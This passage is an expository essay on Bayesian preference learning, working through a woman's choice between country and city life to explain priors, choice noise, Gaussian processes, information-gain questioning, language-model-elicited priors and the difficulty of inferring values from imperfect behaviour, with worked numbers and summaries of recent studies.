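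Four answers that split evenly would return the sister's probability to exactly 0.50. By then she might reasonably suspect that Mara hardly minds where she lives, but she gave θ = 0 zero probability at the start, so no answers can raise that probability. The bell-curve prior avoids this problem because it covers every value of θ.

### Where the confidence comes from

The sister reached 0.95 by assuming β = 1. If she assumes half as much noise (β = 2), the same three answers raise her probability to 0.998, which reduces her doubt from about 1 in 20 to 1 in 400. Mara's own calculation is just as sensitive to the assumed noise. If the noise in her visits had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2, three visits averaging +2 would give a probability of 0.999 rather than 0.87.

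Both calculations also assume that the noise in each observation is independent. Suppose Mara answered all three times during one miserable fortnight at the office, and the noise comes entirely from her mood. She would have given the same answer each time, so the three answers count as one and the probability is 0.73. Three visits in a single sunny week would likewise count as one and give 0.67. If the visits share only half of their noise variance, they count as 1.5 independent visits, and the probability is 0.74.

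Mara could try to estimate the noise from how much her visits differ. With only three visits, the estimate would be very imprecise, because a standard 95% interval for the noise runs from about half the scatter she sees to about six times it. A mood that affects all the visits equally adds no scatter, so close agreement between them would make her overconfident. It would help more to space the visits out and vary the conditions, for example by going in both winter and summer, or both alone and with friends, so that the same chance influences are less likely to affect every visit.

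### What choices can't fix

Even an unlimited number of choices would leave parts of Mara's utility function undetermined. Because only differences in utility affect her choices, her sister can't tell whether Mara would be happy in either place or miserable in both.

A researcher also can't separate the size of a preference from the noise by observing choices. In the logistic formula, β and θ appear only as the product βθ. Someone with a strong preference who answers erratically (θ = 2, β = 1) picks the country 88% of the time, and so does someone with a mild preference who answers carefully (θ = 1, β = 2). The documentation for *logitr* (2022), a software package for fitting these models, points out that infinitely many such combinations give the same choice probabilities. The same problem arises in the more elaborate models that *Nested logit* (2026) considers, which sort the options into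 groups and subgroups, each with its own noise scale. However many levels there are, the researcher still has to fix exactly one scale by convention.

Researchers usually set the noise to 1 and measure utility in units of noise. According to *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026), choice probabilities and the ratios between coefficients are the same under any such convention, but the level of utility is not. So if Mara's choices among cottages show that she weighs quiet twice as heavily as a garden, that ratio is a finding about her. Researchers can likewise express utility in money by dividing everything by the weight on price. Unlike these choices of unit, the assumption that the noise follows a logistic curve is a substantive claim about behaviour, which data could contradict.

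The convention becomes a problem when someone compares people. If Mara wavers and her sister always picks the city, the sister may care more, or she may just be more decisive.

Choices must contain some noise to reveal anything about how much better one option is than another. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) studies a version of the Bradley–Terry model. As the noise in this model shrinks to zero, the better option comes to win every time, so choices reveal only the order of the options. As the noise grows without limit, every choice becomes a coin toss and reveals nothing.

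Letting a person also answer that she notices no difference between two options can give the learner a natural unit of utility. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe a model of this kind, which goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce. In it, a person states a preference only when the gap in utility exceeds a threshold, her just noticeable difference, and the learner can measure utility in multiples of that threshold. This still gives no common unit for two people, because their thresholds may differ.

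### From one number to a whole function

Mara will choose among particular places rather than between "the country" and "the city", and she should be able to learn something about one village from a good weekend in another. A Gaussian process can model this. It is a prior over whole functions, under which the utilities of any finite list of places follow a joint bell-shaped distribution. A function called the kernel determines how strongly the utilities of any two places are correlated.

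Suppose Mara gives each place's advantage over the city the same N(0, 1) prior as before, then visits one village, which feels like +2. Her estimate for that village becomes 0.40, just as it did when θ was a single number. If the kernel gives the next village a correlation of 0.8 with the first, her estimate for the next village becomes 0.8 × 0.40, or 0.32, although she has never been there. Its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.93. Her estimate for a remote island with a correlation of 0.1 rises to only 0.04, and her uncertainty about it barely changes.

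Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues were among those who extended this method to comparisons, where the learner never sees a utility, only which of two options wins. Benavoli and Azzimonti illustrate it with Alice, who is choosing a temperature for her home. Her utility function has three peaks, for exercising, working and relaxing. The kernel is

k(x, x′) = e^(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²))

where x and x′ are temperatures and ℓ, the lengthscale, is 1.5 degrees. The utilities of temperatures one degree apart then have a correlation of 0.80. Two degrees apart it is 0.41, and five degrees apart it is nearly zero.

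Alice answers 19 questions about pairs of whole-number temperatures from 10 to 25 degrees. The learner keeps only the functions from the prior that are consistent with every answer. None of the questions includes 18 degrees, and some of the remaining functions rank 20 above 18 while others rank it below. After 40 of the 120 possible comparisons, nearly all the remaining functions rank 20 higher, even though Alice has never compared the two. This case is favourable because Alice never contradicts herself, the program generates her answers from a known function, and Benavoli and Azzimonti set the lengthscale by hand.

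In a second version of the example, Alice can say that she notices no difference, and she does so for two of the 19 pairs. The learner now concludes with high probability that 20 beats 18 without needing the other questions. With this observation model, it infers more from answers about the same pairs.

The version that requires perfect consistency fails if Alice says one day that 19 is better than 21 and the next day that 21 is better than 19. No function agrees with both answers, so Bayes' rule would divide by zero. Adding noise to the model solves this, because either answer might then be a mistake. But the noisy model treats the disagreement as error, even though Alice may have been exercising on one day and relaxing on the other.

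### Putting conflicting answers together

In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Stuart Armstrong starts with partial preferences, each of which compares two outcomes with everything else held equal. He then combines them into one utility function without assuming that they are consistent.

His agent is a robot that sorts "rubes" (red cubes) and "bleggs" (blue eggs) as they pass on a conveyor belt. Somebody asks the robot about each comparison in many phrasings, and the strength of its preference varies with the wording. Each partial preference therefore has a mean weight and a standard deviation. On average, the robot prefers a rube in the right bin to one in the wrong bin by 20. It also prefers the right bin to the floor by 12 and the floor to the wrong bin by 12. These can't all be correct distances, since the two smaller ones add up to 24, not 20.

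The companion post *toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* gives the rule for combining them. Each preference tries to set the distance between its two outcomes to its own weight w, and the rule finds the utilities that miss these targets by the least. In this case it minimises

Σ w × (w − (U(better) − U(worse)))²

With the floor at 0, the right bin comes out at 10.46 and the wrong bin at −10.46, so they are 20.92 apart, a compromise between 20 and 24.

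The weight w appears twice in this formula, first as the importance the rule gives to a comparison and then as the distance. The companion post accepts that the two could differ in some agents but assumes that they generally go together in people. That assumption is doubtful, since someone may be very sure of a slight preference. It makes little difference in this example, because counting all three comparisons equally would put the bins at 10.67 and −10.67.

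The standard deviations are used only in an optional later step, which subtracts each one from its mean weight so that unsteady preferences count for less. A Gaussian update handles repeated answers better because its uncertainty shrinks as independent answers accumulate, while Armstrong's rule subtracts the same amount however often the robot has answered. Armstrong's rule also produces a single utility function, with no record of how uncertain each part is.

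Missing comparisons cause more trouble than conflicting ones. The robot cares less about bleggs, so Armstrong lowers each blegg weight by 3. The preference for the floor over the conveyor belt had a weight of only 2, so it disappears for bleggs, and no preference compares a blegg on the belt with a blegg anywhere else. Without that comparison, the rule gives both groups the same average utility, so some positions on the belt have positive utility even though the robot thinks every step along the belt makes things worse. Armstrong admits this looks wrong.

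The zero of utility is arbitrary within each group of connected outcomes, so the rule has to specify how utilities in different groups compare. If Mara compared cottages only with cottages and flats only with flats, her sister would likewise have to decide how the utilities of cottages compare with those of flats. A Gaussian process could at least show a wide spread for the difference in utility between a cottage and a flat, so her sister would know to ask Mara to compare the two.

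Rephrasing the questions doesn't remove every kind of error. A reader of Armstrong's post notes that people may struggle to use a consistent scale for values that differ by several orders of magnitude, and may not realize it. An error like this would affect the answers to every phrasing, much like Mara's bad mood.

### Choosing the next question

If Mara's sister can ask only one more question, she should choose one whose answer she expects to teach her the most. Information theory measures her uncertainty about a yes-or-no answer by its entropy:

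h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 when the answer is certain. It might seem best to ask the question whose answer is most uncertain. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, explain why this fails. An answer can be uncertain because the learner doesn't know θ or because the person's answer is random, and only the first kind of uncertainty helps. They therefore subtract the second kind:

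information gain = h(average of p over θ) − average over θ of h(p)

Here p is the probability of a particular answer given θ. The gain equals how much the learner expects her uncertainty about θ to fall. It is large when each value of θ makes one answer very likely and the likely answer differs between values.

The table compares four questions the sister could ask, with θ = 1 and θ = −1 equally likely. In the second question, she assumes the homes differ in utility by 3θ.

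| Question | Chance of the first answer if θ = 1 | If θ = −1 | Entropy of the answer | Entropy once θ is known | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country or city? | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Lonely farmhouse or flat above a station? | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Green front door or blue? | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Lower rent or higher for the same house? | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |

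A learner that looked only for uncertain answers would rate the first three questions equally, and might keep asking about front doors. Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations in which this kind of learner repeatedly asks about the noisiest cases.

One answer to the farmhouse question raises the sister's probability from 0.50 to 0.95, as much as three matching answers to the plain question. This depends on her assumption that θ accounts for the whole difference between the homes. If Mara answered as she did because she hates trains, the sister will mistake that for evidence of how Mara feels about the country.

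The value of a question also depends on what the learner already knows. Once the sister is 95% sure that θ = 1, asking "country or city?" again gains her only 0.03 bits. Finding the best set of questions is computationally hard in general, so most systems choose the best next question and recalculate after each answer. Houlsby and colleagues cite results showing that this approach can do nearly as well as the best set.

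A learner that chooses questions by information gain values every bit about θ equally, even if no answer could change what it does. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, have a robot ask only when it expects the answer to improve its next action by more than a set threshold. In a driving simulation with simulated experts, this robot scored better and asked fewer questions on average than either a robot that asked at random or one that asked when it was most uncertain.

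### Asking about what the teaching missed

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies these ideas to a robot arm that has already had some training. In its example, someone shows the robot how to carry a mug of coffee, carefully avoiding the laptop but paying little attention to how close the mug comes to a person. An ordinary learner treats the whole demonstration as evidence, so it infers that distance from people matters little and has to use its first questions to correct that inference.

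The method sorts the task's features into those the demonstrations taught well, those they taught poorly, and those that are irrelevant. An earlier technique finds the poorly taught features, and a language model identifies the irrelevant ones, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then edits its Gaussian belief about how much each feature matters. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its estimates for the poorly taught ones, and holds the weights of the irrelevant ones near zero. The robot is now most uncertain about the poorly taught features, so choosing questions by information gain leads it to ask about them. It can also tell the person which feature to attend to when she answers.

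Merker and colleagues tested the method in two simulated scenes, each with four relevant features and four distracting objects. The simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features. The researchers then scored the robot's preferred movements by the teacher's true reward. Averaged over all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the edited belief did 13.0% better than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The paper's headline gain of up to 30.8% is the largest single gap, after four questions in one scene with two particular features neglected, so the average is a better guide to what to expect from the method.

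Telling the simulated teacher where to look helped at first, but when only one feature had been neglected, performance peaked early and then declined. Answers about a single feature don't show how to balance it against the others, and the robot came to give that feature too much weight.

Twelve people then answered ten questions in each of two tasks, under all four combinations of ordinary or edited belief, with or without the explanation. The edited belief and the explanation each improved the result significantly (p < 0.001), and each helped more when combined with the other. Participants found the questions easier to answer with the explanation, but they did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn. Some disliked concentrating on one feature when they wanted to balance several.

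The study shows that people can answer these questions well enough for the method to work, which a simulation could not establish. It leaves two harder problems open. The researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study did not test whether the robot could find them itself. They also told the participants what to aim for, such as keeping the mug upright and away from the laptop, so the robot was recovering assigned preferences rather than the participants' own.

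### Learning through conversation

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) uses information gain in a system that recommends investments through conversation. The system can ask a person to choose between two portfolios, say which of two concerns matters more, or confirm a rule such as a limit on risk. A language model words the questions and interprets any free text the person writes, while a separate calculation maintains 200 weighted guesses about the person's preferences.

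Each guess at θ implies a ranking of the portfolios. The system scores every possible question by how much it should reduce disagreement among these rankings, which focuses the questions on the choice of portfolio. If all the plausible values of θ rank the portfolios in the same order, the system has nothing left to ask, even if those values differ widely.

The researchers ran 50 simulations for each of five invented investors, with 75 portfolios to choose from. They measured regret, the gap in utility between the recommended portfolio and the best one. GUIDE's average regret was 0.278 after one exchange and 0.038 after five. Two earlier systems, OPEN and PEBOL, had regrets of 0.678 and 0.651 after one exchange, and GUIDE's regret after five was more than 90% lower than either of theirs.

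Most of GUIDE's early lead seems to come from starting with survey data about real investors and asking which concerns are relevant before comparing portfolios. A version that kept both features but could otherwise ask only for choices between portfolios had a regret of 0.279 after one exchange, almost the same as GUIDE's. The versions that lacked one or both features had a regret above 0.44.

The wider range of questions helped over the next few exchanges but could do harm later. For the young, aggressive investor and the cautious retiree, GUIDE's recommendations quickly reached their best and then fluctuated, while the simpler version improved more steadily and finished with lower regret. Tiwari and colleagues think some late questions looked informative but disturbed estimates that were already good. Expected information gain is only as reliable as the observation model used to calculate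 it, and GUIDE uses a different model for each type of question. The researchers advise stopping the questions once the recommendations settle.

A language model played each investor, working from a hidden list of weights that stayed the same throughout the conversation. The hidden utility function was linear, the same general form that GUIDE assumes. The results therefore show how quickly the system can recover preferences that already exist and roughly fit its model. Tiwari and colleagues leave tests with people to future work, and people may not yet have formed the preferences they are asked about.

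## Where does the prior come from, and how much does it decide?

GUIDE, the system that recommends investments, had an early lead partly because it had survey data before it asked any questions. As Mara's three visits show, any learner with only a few observations depends heavily on its prior.

### The same three visits

In the earlier calculation, Mara leaned neither way before she went. Suppose instead that she has always thought of herself as a city person, so her prior has a mean of −1. She has the same three weekends in the country, which average +2. The table shows what she would believe after those weekends under four different priors.

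| Prior for θ | Visits the prior is worth | Mean after three visits | Probability that θ is above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 2.00 | 0.96 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 4 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Mean −1, standard deviation 1 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Mean −1, standard deviation 0.5 | 16 | −0.53 | 0.13 |

After the same three weekends, Mara could be nearly certain that the country suits her or fairly confident that it doesn't.

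To find how many visits a prior is worth, divide the variance of the noise in one visit by the variance of the prior. The noise has a variance of 4, so a prior with a standard deviation of 1 is worth 4/1 = 4 visits, and one with a standard deviation of 0.5 is worth 4/0.25 = 16. If k is that number,

mean after n visits = (k × prior mean + n × average visit) / (k + n)

After n visits, the prior's share of the weight is k/(k + n). After three visits, this is 57% when k is 4 and 84% when k is 16. If the city person's visits average +2, her estimate rises to zero after two visits when her prior's standard deviation is 1, and after eight when it is 0.5.

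How sure Mara was beforehand matters more here than which way she leaned. Moving the prior mean from 0 to −1 lowers her final estimate by 0.57, and halving the standard deviation lowers it by another 0.81. More visits would shrink these differences, but Mara will have to sign a lease long before she has made a hundred. If she did make a hundred, averaging +2, the three bell-curve priors would give estimates of 1.92, 1.88 and 1.59.

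### Starting from nothing

A flat prior treats every value of θ as equally plausible. It appeals to someone who distrusts her upbringing and wants to go only by what she has experienced. But it makes her take every early observation at face value. If a single weekend feels like +2, she estimates θ as 2 and assigns a probability of 0.84 to the country suiting her, even though the noise is as large as the feeling.

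A very wide prior also implies strong assumptions about behaviour. Suppose Mara's sister tries to assume nothing about θ by using a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Under the logistic choice model with β = 1, she is then assuming a 77% chance that Mara is decisive enough to give the same answer at least 95% of the time.

*Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) reports a related problem in seven datasets of people's choices. Its uninformed learner started with a bell curve centred on zero for the weight on each attribute, such as price or travel time. Before it had seen any of a person's choices, it predicted 25.8% of choices correctly in a survey of Swiss travellers and 21.6% in a record of London journeys. Random guessing would have scored 35% and 25%. A learner that doesn't know whether people like or dislike long journeys tends to predict options with extreme attributes,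 such as walking across London, which few people want to do.

### Other people's preferences

The usual alternative is to start from what other people want. A hierarchical model assumes that each person's θ comes from a bell curve for the whole population, and it estimates the curve's mean and spread from many people's choices. The learner then uses this curve as its prior for a new person. The estimated spread determines how firmly the learner holds that prior. If people hardly differ, one person's unusual choices over a weekend are probably noise.

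This was the best starting point that Arcanjo and colleagues tested. With each person's age, income and similar details added, it predicted first choices on all seven datasets more accurately than every method that lacked population data. But it needs a record of other people's comparable choices, which a new product or service won't have.

A population prior can also mislead the learner about someone unusual. Let d be the distance between Mara's true θ and the population mean, τ the population's standard deviation and σ the standard deviation of the noise in a visit. Averaged over the luck of her visits, the population prior gives a smaller squared error than the visits alone when

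d² < 2τ² + σ²/n

With τ = 0.5, σ = 2 and three visits, the prior helps anyone within 1.35 of the mean. If the population is bell-shaped, that is all but about one person in 150. With very many visits, the limit falls to 0.71 and about 16% of people would do better without the prior, though by then the prior makes little difference to anyone.

So a population prior usually works well for a stranger, but it can badly mislead a learner about the rare person far from the mean. If the population mean is −1 and Mara's true θ is 1, her estimate will on average stay below zero until she has made 16 visits. Until then, a learner that relies on the prior would tell her to stay in the city.

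The harm is greatest if the learner has assumed the wrong shape for the population. Suppose that θ follows a bell curve centred on −1 for nine people in ten and one centred on 1 for the tenth, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. A learner whose prior includes both groups can treat Mara's three good weekends as evidence of which group she belongs to. The probability that she is in the minority rises from 0.10 to 0.58, and the probability that her θ is above 0 is then 0.63. A learner whose prior left out the minority would put the probability that her θ is above 0 at 0.13.

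### Asking a language model

Even without data about other people, a language model may be able to predict roughly what people want. Arcanjo and colleagues propose a method, Agentic-Priors, in which the model describes a person's trade-offs before that person has chosen anything. For the Swiss survey, the prompt might describe a woman aged 39 to 54 who commutes second class and pays her own fare. The model then estimates how many francs she would pay to save an hour of travel, and how much extra she would pay for one kind of transport over another if time and cost were the same.

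The questions are about money because weights in a utility function have no natural unit, so a language model asked for a weight directly would have nothing to base a number on. If the model answers that the commuter would pay 30 francs to save an hour, a minute is worth half a franc to her, and the weight on a minute of travel is half the weight on a franc. After some rescaling, these weights become the mean of a bell-curve prior, which the learner updates by Bayes' rule as the commuter makes choices.

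Arcanjo and colleagues tested the method on 100 people from each dataset, using a fairly small open model, Qwen3-32B. They compared it with the uninformed prior, the population prior and AutoElicit, an earlier method that asks a language model for the mean and standard deviation of each weight, using a hundred different wordings. They also had the language model predict the choices directly, without a prior or choice model. The table gives the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly before it had seen any of that person's choices. All the methods except the uninformed prior had the person's profile.

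| Choices | Uninformed | AutoElicit | Agentic-Priors | Direct prediction | Population prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss travel | 25.8 | 68.5 | 62.5 | 56.7 | 70.3 |
| London journeys | 21.6 | 45.7 | 61.9 | 44.1 | 78.3 |
| New cars, US | 33.6 | 51.5 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 64.1 |
| New cars, China | 36.3 | 44.7 | 43.6 | 41.6 | 50.1 |
| Petrol or electric car | 48.5 | 41.1 | 53.5 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 35.3 | 48.2 | 48.3 | 54.0 |
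| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.7 | 62.7 | 56.1 | 74.5 |

Agentic-Priors beat the uninformed prior by 5 to 40 percentage points on every dataset, and it was significantly more accurate than AutoElicit on London journeys, electric cars and beer. Direct prediction was never significantly better than Agentic-Priors, and it was about 18 points worse on London journeys. When the language model was given the person's earlier choices, direct prediction fell further behind on four datasets as the choices accumulated. On the others, it improved about as fast as the Bayesian learner but started lower.

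The language model's prior often led the uninformed prior only briefly. For London journeys, electric cars and beer, the difference in accuracy disappeared after a single observed choice. Arcanjo and colleagues also fitted population priors to surveys of different sizes, to find how large a survey had to be before its prior beat the language model's. Measured by log-loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, the language model's prior did about as well as a survey of between 6 and 38 people. Measured by accuracy, it matched a survey of about 6 people at most, except for beer, where it matched one of about 65. A survey of 50 customers would therefore usually give a better prior than the language model.

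The datasets are public, so the model's training data may have included published analyses of some of them. These modest figures may therefore slightly overstate how well the model would do with a product that nobody had studied.

The language model was much worse at judging how uncertain it should be. When the researchers asked it for a plausible range for each quantity in the Swiss survey, they had to widen the ranges about sixteenfold before learning was as fast as with a prior that had a fixed standard deviation of 1. Asking eight times and using the spread of the answers gave better predictions at the start, 70.1% correct against 62.5%. After six choices the two priors were about equally accurate, but the narrow prior from the repeated answers had a log-loss of 0.765 against 0.624, because its predictions were still overconfident. Similar answers from one model show that the model is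 consistent, but they are poor evidence that commuters resemble one another.

### Correcting the guesses

A learner could also let Mara correct its conclusions as it reaches them. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) starts from the problem that any two options differ in many ways at once. In its example, a student picks Brown University over Penn State. She probably wanted small classes, and it would be odd to conclude that she prefers names near the start of the alphabet. But a standard preference model treats both explanations as equally plausible if both differences are among its features.

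Their method has a language model list reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then condenses the reasons into ten dimensions for the domain. For films, these include emotional depth, humour and suspense. The learner has a 4,096-number description of each option but uses only these ten dimensions. This is already a strong prior, since it gives every other direction of preference a weight of exactly zero.

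People can then edit what the learner infers. After each choice, the screen shows three statements about what the choice suggests, for instance that the person likes highly emotional films. In one version she can keep or remove each statement. In the other she can move it along a five-step scale from "prefer to skip" to "love". The learner averages these responses into a profile θ̄ and chooses the θ that minimises

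−Σ log P(choice | θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ‖² + (μ/2) × ‖θ − θ̄‖²

The sum is small when θ predicts the person's choices well. The λ term pulls all the weights towards zero, and the μ term pulls them towards the profile. The number μ therefore acts as a precision, like the 1 or the 4 in Mara's priors. Strictly, θ̄ is a second kind of evidence rather than a prior, because the person supplies it while she is choosing, but it enters the calculation where a prior would.

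The researchers ran two preregistered experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. Among participants who saw no statements, the ten discovered dimensions predicted held-out choices better than ten random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

The edits had a smaller and less consistent effect. Compared with using the ten dimensions alone, keeping or removing statements improved predictions by 4.5 points for dilemmas but made no significant difference for films (−0.7 points). Moving statements along the scale improved predictions by 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. The scale may have helped in both because it lets someone say that the opposite of a statement is true, whereas removing the statement only pulls the estimate towards zero. That wouldn't explain why removal worked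 so well for dilemmas.

People who kept or removed statements about films clearly preferred the profile that included their edits, although it predicted their choices no better. They may have recognised something true about themselves that 20 choices were too few to confirm, or they may have liked the profile because they had helped to write it. An endorsement is therefore weak evidence that a profile is accurate.

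The results also depended on μ, which sets how strongly the learner holds the profile. Wojtowicz and colleagues set μ to 2 during the experiment. When they later searched for the best value for the dilemmas, nearly every search returned one between 0.01 and 1, so the original setting had given the edits too much weight. The edits helped most in the first few choices and less as choices accumulated.

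### From one value to another

None of these priors helps much with an outcome that nobody has ever chosen or avoided. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) observes that he has never had to flee a scorpion in his bedroom, yet he values not having one there. He is just as confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would rather not have one. He can infer this because a scorpion threatens things the cousin almost certainly values, such as his health.

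In de Font-Reaulx's account, people value many things because they expect them to lead to something else. If Miriam gets a flu vaccination, she probably values being vaccinated, and she probably values that because she wants to avoid flu. A learner can also reason in the other direction, from her wish to avoid flu to her interest in the vaccine. The value of an outcome o is then

V(o) = r(o) + Σ [expected value of x if o happens − expected value of x if it doesn't]

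where r(o) is what the outcome is worth for its own sake and the sum runs over the things x that it affects. Suppose that having flu is worth −10 to Miriam, and that she thinks vaccination cuts her risk from 30% to 10%. Being vaccinated is then worth −1 − (−3) = 2 to her. If she already believed she was immune, it would be worth nothing.

An ordinary utility function records that Miriam values vaccination at 2, but not why. A learner that stores her reason can predict what she would do if a better vaccine appeared, which it couldn't do from the number alone. Similarly, Mara's sister could rate a village lower because its last bus leaves at six and Mara sings in a choir in the city on Thursday evenings, even though Mara has never mentioned buses.

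De Font-Reaulx thinks this structure makes people's values far more predictable than researchers in AI safety usually assume. He supports the claim with examples and findings from neuroscience, but not with a test of a working system. The scorpion is an easy case because nearly everyone wants to stay healthy, so a learner needs to know very little about the cousin. But whether Mara would give up company for quiet depends on how much she values each for its own sake, which the formula takes as given.

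The person's mistaken beliefs also affect the inference. De Font-Reaulx describes someone who values smoking only because he believes it is harmless. The formula correctly gives smoking a positive value for him, because it uses his own beliefs. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should then help him smoke.

### When the truth isn't on the list

More evidence can correct a prior centred on the wrong value, but not one that gives the truth a probability of zero. Suppose Mara slightly prefers the country, with θ = 0.2, so under the logistic model she says "country" 55% of the time. Her sister still allows only θ = 1 and θ = −1. After 100 answers, 55 for the country and 45 for the city, the odds in favour of θ = 1 are e¹⁰, about 22,000 to 1.

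The sister is now almost certain that θ = 1, which is false. If θ were 1, Mara would have said "country" about 73 times, not 55. This poor fit doesn't lower the sister's confidence, because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another, and θ = −1 fits even worse. Another hundred answers would make her even more certain.

The sister can protect herself by keeping some probability for "none of these". This hypothesis needs an observation model too, so suppose that under it Mara's rate of answering "country" is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the sister gives the hypothesis a prior probability of 1%, the 100 answers raise it to 82%. An artificial agent in the same position could stop and send its operators an error report.

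The warning comes slowly, since 20 answers in almost the same proportion, 11 to 9, raise the probability of "none of these" only from 1% to about 2%. It also doesn't show what Mara does want, so the sister would still have to think of a better hypothesis herself. If she makes the catch-all too vague, it spreads its probability over so many possible observations that it never becomes the most probable hypothesis. A catch-all also can't reveal that a hypothesis is false if that hypothesis predicts the evidence perfectly.

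### Values or mistakes?

Such hypotheses are easy to construct once we allow that people make mistakes. Suppose Mara says she longs to live in the country but renews the lease on her city flat every year. She may value the city more than she admits, or she may value the country and keep putting off the move. A learner could try to choose between these explanations by preferring the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this won't work.

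They describe a person by two hidden parts. One is a utility function u, which they call a reward function. The other is a planner p, which turns the utility function into behaviour and contains all her biases and errors. Her policy π is what she would do in every possible situation:

p(u) = π

An observer sees at most the policy. Even if the observer knows the whole policy, it is compatible with any utility function, because one can always assume a planner that ignores the utility function and produces that policy.

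Now suppose the observer prefers pairs that a short computer program can describe. Every compatible pair contains enough information to generate π, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. But three absurd pairs are only slightly longer than that program:

- Mara values nothing, and her planner makes her follow π regardless.
- Mara values doing exactly what π prescribes in each situation, and she does it perfectly.
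- Mara values doing anything except what π prescribes, and her planner always picks the worst option.

Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that a sensible account of Mara is longer than these, because it has to specify each of her biases and how strong it is. They mention anchoring, where an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay, and ask why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as irrational, so a sensible account seems to contain choices that her behaviour doesn't settle.

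This is the weakest step, and they present it as a conjecture. If Mara's behaviour really does come from wanting things and pursuing them imperfectly, a sensible account could be the shortest way to generate it, even if that account is very long. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, because each would have to contain the sensible one to produce π. An account can also answer more questions than the policy does without needing more code.

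Another part of the argument still holds despite this reply. The reversal that Everitt and colleagues applied to reward signals also works here. Reversing the utility function and having the planner pursue the opposite of whatever it receives makes the program barely longer. A simplicity prior typically halves the probability for every extra bit of length, so if the reversal adds three bits, the reversed account starts with one eighth of the sensible one's probability. If these were the only two accounts, the observer would always assign a probability of one in nine to Mara wanting the opposite of what she seems to want.

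Here the prior determines the conclusion however much data the observer collects, whereas a hundred visits to the country would have nearly removed the influence of Mara's prior. The observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as pursuing it reasonably, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. They add that people must already share some of these, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

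### Which assumptions would be enough?

The standard assumption that people choose well apart from random noise rules out the reversed account, but it can lead a learner to misinterpret systematic errors. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who allows only for noise can't tell whether she underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later. An observer who assumes that she overvalues immediate rewards may conclude that she enjoys writing all night. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds more generally that wrongly assuming rationality can leave a learner worse off than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior.

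An observer who knows the bias can do much better. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* compares an algorithm that allows for such errors with people who saw the same behaviour. Both attributed odd choices to false beliefs or strong temptations instead of treating them as random. The agreement suggests that the model includes some of the assumptions people normally make, though seeing only a few actions often left more than one set of preferences possible. *Human irrationality* adds that a bias can be informative if the learner models it correctly. For instance, someone who exaggerates every risk may take long detours that reveal which outcomes she dreads.

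Shah and colleagues tried to assume less and learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That isn't enough alone, since she could consistently act against her own preferences, so they added a second assumption: either her planning is close to optimal, or the observer already knows what she wants in some of the tasks. In the latter case, the observer can learn what errors she makes in those tasks and allow for the same errors in the others.

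Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated agents moving around a grid, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by a nearby reward. Learning the planner sometimes gave better estimates of what an agent wanted than assuming the wrong bias did. But the neural network used to learn the planner was inaccurate, and its errors outweighed the benefit of learning. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of rationality did better overall. They conclude that, for the foreseeable future, learners will need some built-in knowledge of human biases as well as data.

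Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking inside the person. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his manner that he holds the winning pair. These two utility functions are exact opposites, yet both lead to the same call. If someone could see whether the procedure in Alice's head estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, they could tell which explanation is right. But they would first have to know which part of her brain represents the cards, and that takes further assumptions.

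It would be easier to ask Alice, or to ask Mara whether renewing the lease was a mistake. Her answer would be useful evidence, but Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that it could settle the question. They cite research in which changing the order of questions changed the values people reported, and an experiment in which some participants reversed their view of which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side.

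## When answers change, has the person learned, changed or made something up?

Mara may tell her sister in March that she regrets renewing her lease and in June that she doesn't, so asking her may not settle what she values. Her sister then has to work out why the answer changed. Mara may have answered carelessly, learned something about herself or come to want something different. She may also have had no preference until her sister asked.

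### Four models of the same person

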